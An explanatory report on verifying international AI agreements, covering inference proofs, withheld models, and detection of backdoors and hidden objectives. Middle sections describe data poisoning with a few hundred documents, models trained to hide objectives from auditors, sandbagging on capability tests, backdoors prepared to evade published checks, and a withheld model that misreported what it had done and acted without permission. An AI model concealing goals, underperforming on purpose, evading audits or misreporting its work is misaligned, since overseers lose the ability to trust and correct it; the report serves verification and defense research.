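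FlashProve proves the work of a slightly different model from the one a provider would ordinarily serve. Ordinary inference involves rounding that varies between machines, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. Solberg reports that the two versions gave different most likely next tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest provider that served the ordinary version would therefore sometimes be unable to prove its answer. Song considers this problem more fundamental than the cost. An agreement could require providers to serve the whole-number version, or it could tolerate some failed proofs, which would give a dishonest provider an excuse for its own failures.

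Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choices. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the current system for open-weight models. A rival that wants to protect its weights would have to use something like FlashProve, despite its gaps.

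Rivals would also need to trust the software. Anthropic's team proved the FlashProve protocol's main security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote one of the protocol's two verifiers in Lean. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match. Anthropic has published the code, so another government's experts could look for differences.

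### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no control over their copies.

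A promise not to publish a model is unusual because outsiders would probably notice a violation quickly but could do little about it once the weights were public. Verification should ideally reveal a violation while the other side can still respond. A verifier who wants to prevent publication therefore has to check earlier conditions, such as how many copies of the weights exist and who can access them.

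A check at release covers only the files as they were that day. Users can later remove any filter that comes with an open-weight model or fine-tune the model on their own examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. An altered copy has a different hash, so a verifier who finds one can tell that it isn't the approved version, but can't tell from the hash who changed it or how many other altered copies exist.

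Tests of an open-weight model should include versions that the testers have deliberately altered, because users can remove the model's safeguards. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards reveals less. In some studies, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but another study found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

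Supporters of open release have good arguments too. Published weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and they make AI less dependent on a few companies. For example, independent researchers have used DeepSeek's R1 to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Publication also makes identity checks much easier, because each government can run the same file on its own computers instead of having to trust the developer's.

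Critics answer that publishing a model's weights also gives them to criminals. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developer can't monitor such uses or cut off the users responsible. Casper and colleagues also cite estimates that open-weight models were only about 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so open-weight models could soon have capabilities that the developers of closed models already consider dangerous.

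Public inspection is most valuable when a model has a flaw that its developer can fix in the next version. It helps less when the model is dangerous because of what it can do, since researchers who discover the danger can't remove it from copies already released. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first offer partial access in stages. Outsiders could then report unexpected uses while the developer could still change its plans.

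### What outsiders knew about Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a similar account from The New York Times.

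Any customer could see whether a model called GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in October, but not check why it was withheld, because the evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests. The company's explanation is somewhat credible because it gave up the launch of its most capable model and publicly described the model's faults. Nobody outside the company could see whether employees kept using the model, which the announcement didn't rule out because it concerned only the release.

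Outsiders also can't tell how a shelved model contributes to later ones. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. A developer doing this could continue training from the shelved weights, or have the shelved model write code and training material for its successor. If the developer had given a verifier a hash commitment to the shelved weights, the verifier could later detect an attempt to release the same file under another name. The commitment wouldn't reveal a model trained further from those weights, because further training would change the hash.

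Anthropic only partly withheld its Mythos model. In early 2026 it decided not to release the model publicly because Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and might help attackers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. From April, about 150 organizations received a preview (TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*). In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a version of Mythos blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

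Members of the public could confirm that they had no access to Mythos and could try security questions on Fable, but they couldn't list every organization with access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of undisclosed Indian organizations received it. The list also changed after a US export order shut down other versions. Some early testers kept the preview, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

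The Mythos case also shows why a promise to withhold a model has to define what it covers. If a public model has the same weights as a restricted one and differs only in a filter around it, the developer could be said to have either released or withheld the model. Neither a hash of the weights nor a proof of which weights produced an answer would distinguish the two services. The verifier would have to check the filter, which the developer can change at any time.

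### Evidence that nobody is using a model

A company's internal use of a model may matter more to a rival than the model's public release. AI models now write much of their developers' code and help with research, so a company could keep a promise to withhold a model from customers and still use it to build a stronger one.

Showing that nobody has used a model is much harder. A developer could delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep another copy, and a FlashProve proof for one answer covers only that answer, not the rest of the company's work. To rule out internal use, a verifier would need a full account of the company's chips, which no existing system can provide. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so it would be easier to hide.

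For now, people are probably the best source of information about whether a company is using a shelved model. If thousands of employees used it every day, evaluators working inside the company would probably hear about it. A small team using the model on a few dozen chips could keep this secret much more easily. If that team worked on the next model, even limited use might give the company a large advantage.

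## Could a released model carry hidden aims, and would an audit find them?

A government that downloads a rival's model can confirm that the file is the one the testers approved and still not know how the model will behave in every situation. The developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have planted behavior that the tests didn't reveal. If the government uses the model to write software for its power grid, the planted behavior could affect that software.

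People use the word "backdoor" for many different faults in foreign models. The faults in the table need different checks.

| Fault | Example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor** | A coding model writes insecure code if a request contains a certain phrase | Only when an input contains the trigger |
| **Hidden objective** | A model favors one country's interests in policy discussions and denies it when asked | In many answers, but each could pass for an ordinary opinion or mistake |
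| **Visible bias** | A model refuses to discuss events that its government censors | Whenever someone asks |

A buyer can find a visible bias in an afternoon by asking about sensitive topics, then decide whether to accept it. A backdoor may show no sign until someone uses the trigger. A hidden objective leaves more evidence than a backdoor because it affects many answers. But each slanted answer is weak evidence, because it may be an accident and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

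### Why readable weights don't make behavior readable

Programmers can read the instructions in ordinary software, so if a program deletes its files on a certain date, a reviewer can in principle find the line that checks the date. A model's weights contain no readable instructions of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code packaged with a model, which malware scanners look for, from "model poisoning", in which training puts the hidden behavior into the weights.

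A planted behavior can depend on as many parts of a model as the model's ordinary abilities do. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate a planted negative tone from several models by removing some of their components. At the most severe setting, 90%, the models did no better than chance on a test of general knowledge, but the negative tone appeared more often than before.

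In practice, evaluators learn what a model does by running it, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different prompts of just ten tokens. Random sampling works on a data center's records because a large violation leaves many false records, but an attacker who plants a backdoor decides how rare its trigger is. If one request in a billion sets it off, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of including such a request.

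Evaluators improve on random sampling by testing the situations that worry them, but they can't test situations that nobody has thought of. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that, during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found internal signs that the model was treating some situations as tests, although it didn't mention this in its written output.

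### An experiment with 250 documents

An attacker may need very little access to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest learned from 260 billion tokens of text. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

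A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

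The planted behavior was only gibberish output, which is easy to measure but of little use to a spy. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold.

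The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. But in earlier Anthropic experiments, which Microsoft cites, some planted behavior survived safety training. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, so the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in the largest models is still unknown.

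These results make it harder to assign blame under an agreement. Anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a developer's training data might plant a simple backdoor, so finding one in a released model wouldn't prove that the developer put it there. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models also tend to pass through several hands, often in different countries, and that anyone who modifies them could add a backdoor.

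### Auditing a model with a known secret

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

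A government that downloads a rival's open-weight model usually gets no training data, so a success rate of three out of four probably overstates its chances of finding a hidden aim. Negotiators who want useful audits would have to ask for access to the training data as well as the weights. Developers guard that data closely, partly because it shows how they built the model.

Newer tools may reduce auditors' need for training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two extra copies of the model under study, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the relevant information. In tests on a model with deliberately planted misbehavior, AI auditors with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed without the training data.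 But the training rewards good reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so auditors still have to confirm the descriptions by other means.

### AuditBench

One hidden objective is too few to judge an auditing method by, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some flattered users or invented citations, while others subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose the behavior when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each version and ended with ten guesses about its planted behavior. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

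The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of in the usual conversation format. Anyone who holds the weights can always do this, but a company that offers only a chat service can prevent it. An open-weight release is therefore easier to audit in at least one respect, even if nobody can interpret the weights.

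Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior and trained the model not to disclose it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against disclosure. The average was 22.2% when the model had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. On those models, no tool beat the plain chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide an objective would presumably choose the training that made audits hardest, so the lower figure is the better guide for a verifier.

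Tools that look inside the model helped less than tools that generated more varied prompts. On the easiest models to audit, the internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed internal activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

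In other cases, a tool that examined the model's internal workings helped the agent find the hidden behavior. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks a model's activity into features that people can label. With two of the tools that generated prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts each.

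A real audit would be harder in one way, because the agent in AuditBench knew that every model had something to find. A government examining a rival's model would not know whether it did. Since ordinary models also have unplanned quirks, the government would have to decide which of its ten guesses, if any, described something deliberate. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop throughout training. More capable auditing agents, however, may make better use of the tools.

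Some arms control rules would depend on tests of what a model can do, and a model might do badly on purpose. Taylor and colleagues built models that underperformed on such tests and found that auditors could not identify these models by questioning alone. A low test score would therefore not be enough to show that a model is within a government's limit on dangerous capabilities.

### Searching for the trigger

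An auditor who suspects a backdoor can look for its trigger, and researchers tested several ways of doing this in 2026. Microsoft's scanner uses the fact that language models tend to memorize parts of their training data, including the poisoned parts. It collects memorized text, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether any has effects typical of a trigger, such as making the reply unusually predictable. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. In their most successful search, they tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each set off the suspected behavior. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger with a calculation on the weights, without running the model.

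| Check | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of memorized text | Caught 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Found no working trigger for some of six models that wrote insecure code |
| Search through tokens | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Ranked it below third place in 11 cases |
| Calculation on the weights | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in small models | Found 0 of 2 when the attacker had prepared for the check |

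The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion weights, and the company recommends using the scanner with other defenses "rather than a silver bullet".

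The token search also looks stronger in the table than it would be in an audit. The researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the correct position. This tested whether the trigger would stand out, which is an easier task than finding it. An auditor could try every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, but for a two-token trigger there would be more than 16 billion combinations to try. Three automated methods that searched without a list never found the trigger and instead kept finding strings that broke the model's safeguards in general.

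All these checks work best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text. Some of the ToxScreen models were triggered only by a topic, and became negative whenever a particular well-known person came up in conversation. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search through tokens can't find it unless the auditor already suspects that person. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. In a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor.

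Triggers based on a topic tend to spread to related topics. A backdoor that the ToxScreen team tied to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. An auditor who tests a related topic might therefore notice something odd without finding the exact trigger.

Khilar's result shows why a published check may not stay effective. The attacker in the last row of the table had trained the model with the check in mind, and the backdoor still worked every time. A trace of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better calculation might find it, but the attacker could then prepare for that too. A verifier could keep its newest checks secret, but the inspected party would then have to accept an accusation based on a method it couldn't examine.

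Backdoors are easier to investigate once the trigger is known, for example after an incident. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights in which a known trigger switched the output to French or German. Researchers could use the models' internal activity to tell prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that best revealed the trigger didn't necessarily control the response, so recognizing a backdoor and disabling it may require different tools.

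A government could also monitor the model while using it, accepting that it may never find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes monitors that used a test model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. They distinguished these moments from normal ones almost perfectly, in some cases without any information about the trigger. The paper also reports a form of extra training that made backdoors easier to remove. In both cases, researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the results don't show how the methods would perform against a hostile state.

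### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain models, even better tests could not find every backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few digits in any application to get it approved. The model otherwise behaves as the bank ordered.

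A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every test that runs in a practical amount of time raises the alarm about equally often for backdoored and clean models:

P(alarm if backdoored) - P(alarm if clean) ≈ 0

A test could still catch every backdoored model by always raising the alarm, but it would then flag every clean model as well.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof has two main versions. In one, the tester can send the model inputs but can't look inside it. An attacker can then backdoor any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, provided nobody can forge digital signatures. Without the attacker's secret key, a tester couldn't find even one input for which the backdoored model and the original gave different outputs.

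In the other version, the tester sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting this would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any practical computer. A similar construction for another type of neural network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points, all connected to one another, in a large random graph. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the tampering that relies on it would no longer be guaranteed to be undetectable.

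The theorem doesn't show that today's language models contain such backdoors, or even that they could. The version in which the tester sees everything covers only two types of network, both far simpler than a language model. The version for any classifier assumes that the tester can't see the weights, but anyone can inspect the weights of an open-weight release. The practical lesson is that passing a test, however good, can't prove in general that a model has no backdoors.

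*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) identifies a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which tell the model how to respond. If such an attacker succeeds, the model has learned the rule for recognizing triggers from those examples. A defender with equally many examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's rule misses 2% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, for example, the defender's copy would be wrong on at most 2% of inputs. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

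Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, so it doesn't help a government that doesn't yet know whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to someone who can change the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. A state that trains and releases its own model has that access, so the result is more reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data than about a dishonest developer.

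Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The developer would have to prove that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that it couldn't choose alone. Rivals could generate these numbers together, as in the proposal for network taps, but nobody can yet verify the training of a large model. A buyer also can't count on removing a backdoor with a little extra training, because the version based on digital signatures can survive it.

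### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese open-weight models have made these questions urgent for other governments. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. This is a serious weakness but not a backdoor. The tricks are widely known and work for anyone, so a buyer can find the problem with ordinary tests.

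Weak safeguards can make a backdoor harder to find, because a trigger that removes safeguards hardly stands out when many other inputs do the same. In one ToxScreen model, a typical random token was enough to make the model comply with 53% of harmful requests.

A finding by the American security company CrowdStrike looks more like a trigger. In November 2025 the company reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time when prompts contained nothing politically sensitive, and about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A user in Tibet could get less secure software with no sign that anything was wrong.

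CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have had side effects on unrelated work. Betley and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. R1 might also have learned from poorer code in documents that mention Tibet. To distinguish sabotage from these explanations, investigators would probably need DeepSeek's training data and records, which the company hasn't published.

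Neither set of tests shows that anyone deliberately put a backdoor in R1. Fedasiuk warns that Chinese models might contain deliberate backdoors but doesn't name a major open-weight model found to contain one. He also cites a count of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. These files may contain malicious code, which is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights.

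The lack of a proven case is weak evidence of safety, because the available checks would miss many backdoors. This is equally true of American releases, and a Chinese ministry that downloads one has no better way to rule out a hidden function.

### How far developers trust their own tools

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. A complete explanation would let an auditor determine whether a model had a hidden objective, but two of the leading teams have moved away from seeking one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward more immediate problems. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar shift toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

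*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that tools for reading a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and auditors who rely on that method will see less of what leads to an answer.

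Anthropic has already used one such tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider them finished. Anthropic's team also has full access to the company's model weights, the training data and the people who built the models, whereas a government auditing a rival's release would normally have only the weights.

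## How sure must a verifier be, and what should follow an alarm?

No check on chips, data centers or models can rule out cheating, so a government that wants to limit AI has to decide how much doubt it can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests, and their proposals differed by four inspections a year.

### Three inspections or seven

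Seismometers could detect an underground nuclear test from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried that the inspectors would spy. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security measures while the inspectors traveled. The United States had already cut its demand from 12–20 inspections a year to 8–10, and Kennedy had hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its offer of two or three. But Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had hinted at accepting two to four, which the negotiator denied.

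By March the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were offering three. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, complaining of a "deadlock based upon the question of number" and wondering about settling on five. In April the Americans and British proposed 30 inspections over seven years, according to a news story in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963). Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his earlier offer. The treaty the three countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

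Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, not figures from seismologists. Suppose seismometers recorded 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a test. Three random inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota would have brought them close to certainty.

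### What inspectors found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its early inspections concentrated on sites that countries declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules through agreements called Additional Protocols, which require countries to declare more kinds of sites and make it politically much easier for the IAEA to visit suspicious ones. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. An AI agreement that let inspectors count every chip in declared data centers, but go nowhere else, would have the same weakness as the early nuclear inspections.

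Inspectors did well when they had one specific thing to look for. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that American inspectors enforcing a ban on certain missiles spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container large enough to hold one, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. But inspecting what leaves a factory cannot detect missiles that have already left. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States discovered only in 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. It found out because East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own.

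Baker and colleagues note that states have violated the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no member had done so by 2021. This unused right may still deter cheating, though a cheat could also conclude that other members are too cautious to use it. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make such inspections routine enough that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation.

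### Finding a violation in time

In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Krass reviewed almost 40 years of arms control. Krass concluded that a verification system can remain workable only if the standard is to detect militarily significant violations early enough for the other side to respond. Krass argued that treating every possible violation as equally important produces political tensions that the system can't survive.

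The IAEA applies a similar standard. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the agency's core task as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The Foreign Service Journal's standard also covers what follows detection, since an agreement is "effectively verifiable" only if, among other things, the injured side has remedies that would reverse the damage in time.

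Critics thought this standard was too lenient toward the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification had failed to deter Soviet violations and that many of these were militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile. The dispute was partly about the evidence and partly about what counted as significant. Krass recalls that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported good Soviet compliance with the arms limits of the 1970s, and that the Reagan administration rejected those limits on the same evidence. Defining significance in an agreement would not prevent such a reversal, but it would make it visible.

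For AI, a significant violation would have to be defined by what a hidden project could achieve and how quickly. The table shows how long secret chips would take to complete training runs of two sizes if each chip ran at a third of an H100's full speed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 months | 9.5 years |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | 11 months |
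| 100,000 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |

Suppose a verifier searches for hidden sites once a month, and each search has an independent 30% chance of finding a site with 10,000 chips. If the dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP, the verifier can search about 11 times before the run ends, which gives it a 98% chance of finding the site. If 10^25 FLOP is enough, it can search only once, with a 30% chance of success. The verifier could search more often, but Baker and colleagues estimate that making a check several times faster generally multiplies its cost by about the same factor.

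A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The power grid would normally reveal a load of that size, but the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a comparable amount, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. Researchers have also considered undersea data centers, but according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether these could work at the scale needed to train a leading model.

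The amount of computing that fits in a hidden site is also growing. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so in three years a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much as today. Meanwhile, better algorithms lower the compute needed for a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first method to reach its "enforcement breaking point", where it stops working. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could forever prevent violations at a fixed level of compute. An agreement could still give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

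A violation discovered late would also be harder to correct than under most earlier treaties. Inspectors who find a banned missile can watch its owner destroy it, but a government that has finished a model can copy the weights to a place inspectors will never see. Missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, offer a partial precedent. According to Krass, a ban on testing them in the 1960s would have been simple to verify, whereas limits on the finished missiles were much harder to check. Large training runs are similarly easier to detect than the models they produce, so if verification begins only once a model is finished, inspectors lose their best chance to catch a violation.

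### When cheating does not pay

A verifier doesn't need to catch every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to stop a state from trying. This deterrence works on a government that wants to stay in the agreement while secretly breaking it, but not on one that is willing to break it openly, since that government can withdraw.

Let p be the chance that others detect the cheating, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

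p × C > G

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $20 billion to a state, and being caught would cost it $100 billion through sanctions, lost chip supplies and the end of its rivals' restraint. These numbers are invented. The expected cost of cheating exceeds the gain once the chance of detection passes 20%. At 30%, the expected cost is $30 billion, so a rational government would comply even though it would probably get away with cheating.

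If the government thinks its rivals would punish a proven violation only half the time, the expected cost of cheating falls to $15 billion and cheating pays again. Doubling the chance of a response would help as much as doubling the chance of detection, and might cost far less than a new generation of sensors. Early detection also helps, because a state caught halfway through the run may never get the $20 billion.

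By the same formula, a $100 billion cost would not deter a government that believed the secret model would be worth $500 billion, even if detection were certain. The other states would have to impose a much higher cost or stop the training run before it produced anything.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If an honest state has a chance q of being punished for something it didn't do, it already expects to lose q × C by complying. Cheating adds only the difference, so the condition becomes

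(p - q) × C > G

If cheats face a 30% chance of punishment and honest states a 15% chance, cheating raises the expected penalty by $15 billion, and the state in the example would still cheat. A verifier that becomes more suspicious of everyone may therefore deter less cheating. Krass describes a related danger, that a system designed mainly to guarantee detection will "see too much" and overload itself with ambiguities and suspicions.

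### Twenty-seven thousand alarms a day

False alarms from power monitoring could quickly overload an AI verifier. Kimpson's single-GPU monitor raised one alarm per 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 monitors would raise about 27,000 alarms a day, even if every owner was honest.

The figure is only an illustration, because it rests on one alarm, which came while the GPU was idle, as it was for nearly all of the test. A real system would also differ from 10,000 copies of the experiment, perhaps by using one sensor for a whole rack or requiring suspicious readings to last longer before raising an alarm. Some causes, such as a software update, could set off thousands of alarms at once, which a single explanation would resolve.

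A second check could remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kimpson also ran the recordings through a classifier that had learned to recognize training from examples. It raised three false alarms during inference and none while the GPU was idle, the reverse of the first monitor's pattern. Requiring both to agree before raising an alarm would have eliminated all four false alarms. Both had caught every episode of hidden training, but the classifier did not flag undeclared work unrelated to AI, so the combined rule would miss such work. The rule would therefore suit a ban on training better than a requirement to declare everything.

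The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of further checks. It assumes that a cheat sets off ten genuine alarms a day among the 27,000 false ones, and that each further check dismisses 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the genuine ones.

| Stage | False alarms a day | Genuine alarms a day | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitor | 27,000 | 10 | 0.04% |
| After a second check | 270 | 9 | 3% |
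| After a third check | 3 | 8 | About three quarters |

Human investigators could handle 11 alarms a day but not 27,000. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but two programs that read the same current may fail together. Rerunning the declared work would be a better third check, because it relies on records instead of power readings.

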